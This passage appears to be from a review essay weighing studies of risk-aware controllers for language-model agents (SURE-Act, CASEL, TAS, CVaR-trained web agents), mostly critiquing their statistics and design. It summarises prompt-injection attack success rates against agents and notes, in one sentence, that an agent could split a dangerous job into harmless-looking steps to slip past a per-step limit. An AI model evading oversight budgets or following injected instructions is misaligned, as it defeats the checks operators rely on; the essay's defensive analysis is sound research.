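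Those 330 divisions reuse the same 82 families of tasks, each a group of variants of one task, so they are not 330 independent tests. When the researchers resampled whole families, the evidence for the ranking loss became weaker. In a separate comparison, the controller beat the best single type of action by 0.0092, while perfect choices would have beaten that type by 0.1107. The interval for the controller's gain included zero after resampling by family. On 89 families that were new to the controller, its gain was zero.

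The controller also did not learn when to ask the user a question. It chose to ask in only 0.36% of decisions. In 24 matched pairs of cases, a missing fact was either in the environment, where the agent could look it up, or known only to the user. The controller preferred looking it up every time.

### One outcome per action

Each of the 3,115 outcomes came from a single run. When Liu and colleagues repeated the process three times, changing only the random seed, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. An agent trained on one run per action therefore learns partly from random variation between runs.

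The ranking loss has another weakness, which matters more for rare disasters. Liu and colleagues prove that, with one run per action, it favours the action that wins more often, even if the other is better on average. In the folder example, the $8 check catches a failure in 2.7% of cases and prevents an average loss of $715 when it does. In the other 97.3%, the agent would have been $8 better off without it. Checking is better by about $11 on average, but an agent trained on the ranking loss alone would learn to skip it.

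SURE-Act can avoid this mistake because its training also rewards accurate predictions of success, cost and error, which pushes it toward the averages. But comparing which of two runs went better is a poor way to learn about one-in-a-thousand losses.

### Intervening less often

When SURE-Act controlled the agent for whole tasks, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the agent's overall ToolSandbox score by 0.0707. This score measures how many of a task's milestones the agent reached, and is zero if the agent made a critical error. In the training data, the agent made its own choices after each forced action, so the controller was not trained on long series of forced actions.

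As a simple remedy, the researchers made the controller hand the rest of the task back to the agent after proposing the same type of action three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23% of decision points, and the overall score rose above that of the unmodified agent. The table shows the changes, with 95% intervals from resampling whole families.

| Agent and tasks | Change in overall score | Interval | Change in rate of critical errors |
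|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, development tasks | +0.0344 | −0.019 to +0.080 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-4B, new tasks | +0.0575 | −0.006 to +0.130 | +0.012 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | +0.0216 | −0.021 to +0.066 | +0.004 |
| Qwen3-14B, new tasks | +0.0252 | Not reported | Not reported |

With the controller, the agent reached 5.6 percentage points more of its milestones on the development tasks. Every reported interval includes zero, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of task. Critical errors also became more common, even though the controller's score penalises them. An operator who thinks a critical error is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a completed task is good would be better off without the controller. On the new tasks with Qwen3-8B, that threshold is about 7. Liu and colleagues say their result is about competence, not safety.

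It is also unclear whether the score contributed to the gain. The researchers tried a schedule that overrode the agent about as often as SURE-Act did, but always with the same type of action. SURE-Act beat this schedule by 0.0197 in one experiment and 0.0136 in a repeat, and both intervals included zero. Some of the benefit may come from occasionally overriding the agent with any sensible type of action.

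SURE-Act outscored a decision rule adapted from SAGE-Agent by 0.1506 and one adapted from Calibrate-Then-Act by 0.1438, with both intervals well above zero. However, each adaptation used only one rule from a larger system, and both rules overrode the agent at every decision point. Across nine rules, those that intervened more tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.77. The large margins are probably due more to how often the rules intervened than to how well they scored the options.

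An attempt to test the controller on a second benchmark, τ²-bench, failed. The controller handed the task to a person at all 6,771 decisions. Liu and colleagues had cut their runs short to save computing, and the benchmark gives zero to any run that stops early. Only a handover ended a run properly, so it was the only action that could score above zero. They drew no conclusion about the controller from this test.

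### Scrutiny in proportion to consequence

CASEL chooses how much scrutiny an action gets instead of which action to take. Zhang and colleagues tested it in a simulation with no language model. They ran 20 repetitions, each with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions. Of the actions, 58% only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Every action had a true chance of failure and a true consequence between 0 and 1. CASEL received noisy estimates of both and chose one of four ways to handle the action.

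| Handling | Share of failures that remain | Computing cost | Available for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run directly | 100% | 0 | All actions |
| Verify | 42% | 1.0 | All actions |
| Try in a sandbox, an isolated copy | 15% | 1.6 | Reversible changes |
| Ask for human approval | 4% | 2.2 | Irreversible actions with a high estimated consequence |

CASEL minimises the sum of the remaining expected loss and weighted penalties for computing and interaction. At the weights in the main comparison, verifying adds 0.0116 to this total and removes 58% of the expected loss, so it is worthwhile if the expected loss is above 0.02. An action with a 10% chance of failure therefore runs directly if the consequence is 0.1 but gets scrutiny if it is 0.5.

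The next table compares CASEL with simpler rules that gave the strongest available precaution to the actions they ranked highest. Every method except the one in the first row used the same amount of computing. A task had a severe side effect if at least one action with a consequence of 0.45 or more failed.

| Rule | Tasks with a severe side effect | Average harm per task | Tasks with no failure | Actions sent for approval |
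|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.5% | 0% |
| Rank by probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Rank by probability times consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 46.6% | 0% |
| CASEL with a task-wide budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 45.8% | 4.3% |

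Ranking by probability wasted precautions on errors that would have done little harm. CASEL avoided this and had fewer than half as many tasks with severe side effects. Simply multiplying probability by consequence did slightly better than CASEL on both measures of harm, but led to 45% more requests for approval. When the researchers equalised total overhead, including the burden on people, severe side effects occurred in 6.2% of tasks with multiplication and 7.0% with CASEL, and average harm was almost the same.

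Most of the benefit therefore came from estimating severity at all, while choosing the precaution with the lowest total cost mainly saved people's time. The direction of the main result is also unsurprising, because the measure of success counts only failures with large consequences and the probability ranking did not use information about consequences.

### What the simulation assumes

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of CASEL's gain to matching the precaution to whether an action is reversible, because severe side effects rose to 15.53% when verification was the only precaution CASEL could take. But that version also lost sandboxing and approval, CASEL's two most effective precautions, so the comparison reflects their assumed strength as well as the value of knowing what can be undone.

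Those strengths are assumptions. If every precaution were half as effective, severe side effects would occur in more tasks, at 21.0%. The rate also rose when the estimated probabilities were halved (to 16.6%) and when the estimated consequences were halved (to 18.8%), because fewer actions then looked worth checking. Ranking by probability still did worse in all three cases, with rates between 23.4% and 25.9%. The order of the rules is therefore more trustworthy than any of the percentages, and the researchers say that the simulation doesn't show how CASEL would perform in use.

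Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error by 94.5%, but it reduced severe side effects only from 8.22% to 7.02%. When the total amount of computing is fixed, the order of the actions matters more than the exact probabilities. An operator who sets the weights in advance, without adjusting them to meet that total, has more reason to worry about calibration.

In another test, the user's intention was unclear in 10% of actions. Letting CASEL ask the user about these actions lowered the rate of severe side effects from 19.1% to 8.4%. Using the same amount of computation without recognising the unclear requests lowered it only to 18.5%, because verifying an action can't establish what the user meant. The test assumed that asking a question clears up 95% of such misunderstandings.

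### A threshold with a guarantee

CASEL can also limit the average loss from actions that run without scrutiny. It allows direct execution only if an action's estimated expected loss is below a threshold. The operator tests several thresholds on past cases and accepts one only if

observed average loss + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)) ≤ ε

Here ε is the risk budget, K is the number of thresholds tested, n is the number of past actions that ran directly under the threshold, and δ is the permitted chance of error. The square root allows for bad luck in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted threshold keeps the true average loss within the budget. The past actions must be independent, so the operator can use only one from each task.

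With 40,000 past actions, 20 thresholds and a δ of 10%, the allowance was about 0.010. The true average loss was only 0.0048, so most of the budget covered uncertainty. The method accepted no threshold for a budget below 0.014. At 0.014, the share of actions that ran directly fell from 69.1% to 62.3%. The true loss never exceeded the budget in these tests. An operator would need about 2.6 million actions that ran directly to reduce the allowance to 0.001, so the rule is of little use for guaranteeing a very small loss.

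### A tail limit for agents under attack

Unlike CASEL, the TAS system described in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has a tail term. TAS protects agents from attackers who try to make them do something harmful, for example by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

Before each step, TAS samples 200 possible model outputs and gives each a risk score. It then averages the highest 5% of the scores and compares that average with what remains of a budget of 20 for the whole task. If the average is too high, TAS rejects the action and tries another. After three failed retries, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the task.

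Pan and colleagues also tested versions with one part removed. The table shows their results, averaged over four large models. Direct attacks are in the request, and indirect attacks are in other material the agent receives.

| Version | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% | 61.8% |
| TAS | 45.2% | 29.7% | 63.6% |
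| Overall average instead of the tail | 78.9% | 46.8% | 58.9% |
| No extra weight on the worst costs | 62.5% | 38.7% | 55.2% |
| One sample instead of 200 | 75.5% | 45.3% | 62.6% |
| No budget | 85.5% | 55.0% | 62.9% |

TAS clearly made attacks less successful. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%, while the share of tasks completed rose from 56.7% to 63.3%. But Pan and colleagues chose the budget and the tail fraction from tests with direct attacks on the same four models, so the figures for those attacks may somewhat overstate the benefit of TAS.

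Replacing the tail with an average seems to remove nearly all the protection, but the average version may have done badly simply because it was more lenient. An average of 200 costs is lower than an average of the highest few, and the paper doesn't mention lowering the budget to match. A fairer test would lower the average version's budget until both versions completed the same share of harmless tasks, then compare how often attacks succeeded.

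Some differences are also too large for the stated changes to explain. Each weight within the tail is within 2.5% of an equal weight, so replacing them with equal weights could change a tail estimate by at most 2.5%. Yet the success rate of direct attacks rose from 45.2% to 62.5%. Without a budget, TAS should have no basis for rejecting anything, so it should perform like the undefended agent. But with GPT-4o, direct attacks succeeded 73.3% of the time without the budget and 55.5% of the time without any defence. Either the versions differed in other ways or the results vary greatly between runs.

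### What the tail estimate contains

With 200 samples and a tail of 5%, each estimate is based on 11 costs. That is enough to notice an output that the model produces one time in 20, but an output it produces one time in 1,000 has only about an 18% chance of appearing among the 200 samples.

The samples also vary only in what the model writes, not in what its action does to the world, so a tail measure of this kind is better suited to erratic model output than to an uncertain environment. For example, if an agent proposes to delete a folder, all 200 samples may contain the same command. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the folder holds valuable records then affects the result only if the risk scorer accounts for it.

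The risk scorer combines fixed rules with a rating from another language model. The benchmarks determine whether an attack succeeded, so the main results are measured independently of this scorer. But Pan and colleagues' evidence that TAS shortens the tail of risk costs uses the same scorer that TAS used to reject actions, so the remaining actions would naturally score well. The scorer's prompt also has an optional field for the attacker's goal, which a real defender wouldn't know, and Pan and colleagues don't state whether the tests used it.

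On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, TAS wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless cases, although the other defences had more false alarms. It also used 2.34 times as much computing as the undefended agent. When the researchers deliberately made 10% of the risk scores wrong, attacks succeeded only slightly more often, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 63.6% to 59.4%.

### Why the findings on a shared budget conflict

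A task-wide budget helped TAS but made CASEL perform worse. CASEL's budget is a ledger that adds up the estimated expected losses of all the actions CASEL runs directly. Any action that would take the total past 0.08 needs scrutiny. Severe side effects occurred in 11.82% of tasks with the ledger and 7.02% without it.

This makes sense because harm in the simulation adds up across actions, so the benefit of checking one action doesn't depend on the earlier ones. But when the ledger is full, CASEL has to check even nearly harmless actions late in the task. Total computing was equal, so this left less for checking dangerous actions. The ledger version also sent only half as many actions for approval, which was the most effective precaution.

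The ledger didn't reliably enforce its own limit either. Its guarantee holds only if the estimates never understate an action's expected loss, but they understated it for 54% of the actions that ran directly. The harm from those actions exceeded the budget of 0.08 by 2%. About half of all the harm came from actions that failed despite a precaution, and the ledger doesn't count that harm.

The studies differ in almost every respect that matters for a budget.

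| | CASEL | TAS |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Random errors in a simulation | Attacks on language-model agents |
| What the budget limits | Expected loss of unchecked actions | Cost so far plus the tail cost of the next step |
| When the budget runs out | More scrutiny | Rejection, and eventually the end of the task |
| Alternative to the budget | Scrutiny based on each action's risk | No limit |
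| Computing | Equal for both versions | More than twice that of the undefended agent |

The most important difference between the two studies is what they compared a budget with. Zhang and colleagues compared a shared budget with scrutiny that already targeted risky actions. Pan and colleagues removed the budget without replacing it, so their test shows that a limit is better than none, but not that a limit for the whole task is better than a separate limit for each step.

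A separate limit might have worked nearly as well for TAS. Under its fixed rules, a harmless read can count for as little as 0.4 against a budget of 20, while an irreversible action in the highest risk class counts for at least 26.4. The language model's rating then adjusts these figures, but if the adjustment is small, one such action exceeds the budget on its own.

The best reason to keep a running total is that an agent can divide a dangerous job into steps that each look harmless, but neither study tests this. CASEL's simulated actions had fixed sizes and did no extra harm in combination. The TAS experiments involved real sequences of steps, but the reported results don't separate attacks that need a combination of steps from attacks that need only one.

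### A score that only saves computing

Other systems use a similar formula to control how long an agent works. *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores five options: answering, retrieving a document, calling a tool, verifying and stopping. The score is the expected gain minus weighted penalties for cost, uncertainty and repeating earlier work. It has no term for losses from failure or for tail risk.

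They tested it on 200 HotpotQA questions and compared it with ReAct, a common design in which the model freely alternates between reasoning and using tools. They measured accuracy with F1, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes.

| Method | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.266 | 547 |
| Utility score | 0.236 | 1,294 |
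| Utility score with better detection of repetition | 0.237 | 1,157 |
| Utility score without the expected gain | 0.262 | 2,717 |

The advertised 10.6% token saving is relative to the same system with cruder repetition detection. The agent using the utility score gave worse answers than ReAct and used more than twice as many tokens. Asking the model to estimate several quantities before each step probably accounts for some of this.

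The model's own estimates of expected gain and uncertainty were also poor. Their correlations with the accuracy of the final answer were only 0.15 and 0.01, respectively. The score does make an agent's decisions easier to inspect, since an operator can see which term led it to continue, but it doesn't make them better when the estimates are so weakly related to accuracy.

Such a score might be more useful if it included the cost of unreliable tools. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system called INTENT that predicts the tool calls likely to follow each option and estimates a risk-adjusted cost for the whole sequence. A cheap tool that often fails can then rank below an expensive one that works the first time.

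### A web agent trained with CVaR

*Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (Ma, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is the study whose design most resembles the full S(a), but it is also the hardest to trust. It trained agents to extract information, compare prices and fill in forms on websites. The training objective includes the benefit; limits on requests, delays and failure losses; and a CVaR term for the worst 10% or 20% of losses.

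In the notation used here, with X₁ to X₃ for requests, delay and failure losses and b₁ to b₃ for their limits, the printed joint objective is

E[B] + Σ λᵢ·(E[Xᵢ] − bᵢ) + η·CVaR(L)

Maximising this would reward an agent for exceeding its limits and causing severe losses, while minimising it would penalise success. The signs before the λ terms and the CVaR term should be negative, and an earlier formula in the same paper does subtract the λ terms. This may be only a misprint, but the paper doesn't show which formula the training program used.

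According to Ma and colleagues, the agent with the CVaR term completed 80.5% of tasks and failed in 12.5%, compared with 72.3% and 18.2% for an agent without constraints. However, the agents didn't face the same test, because the penalty factor for failures was 1.0 to 1.5 for the unconstrained agent and 2.0 to 3.5 for the one with CVaR. The paper also gives inconsistent limits, with 12 requests in one section and 35 in another. Ma and colleagues don't report error margins or the number of training runs.

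Even if the figures are right, they measure only how often the agent failed. A tail term could make failures less frequent without reducing the worst losses. The size of those losses needs measuring too, because Tetteh and Fleming's robots still had severe losses in navigation tasks despite a penalty on the tail.

### What these experiments leave untested

None of these studies has compared a tail term with a larger weight on expected loss under equal conditions. Such a test would give two agents the same estimates and options, but one would have a higher λ and the other a positive η. Both weights would be set so that the agents complete equally many tasks at equal cost. If the agent with the tail term still caused fewer severe losses, the term would have reduced them more than a higher λ could.

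The tasks would need frequent small failures as well as rare severe ones. Otherwise the tail could include every failure, and CVaR would track the average, as in the choice between checking the folder and asking its owner. The test would also need many runs, each of which takes several model calls. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes allocating more of the samples to the steps that most affect the worst runs.

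Nobody has yet used measured effects of precautions in a rule like CASEL's. Lin and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated chance of failure isn't enough to work out how much a precaution would improve the result. Researchers could measure this by copying the environment, as Liu and colleagues did, and running each action with and without a check or an approval request.

The weights are also untested. None of these studies got its weights from the people who would bear the losses and then asked those people whether they preferred the agent's choices.
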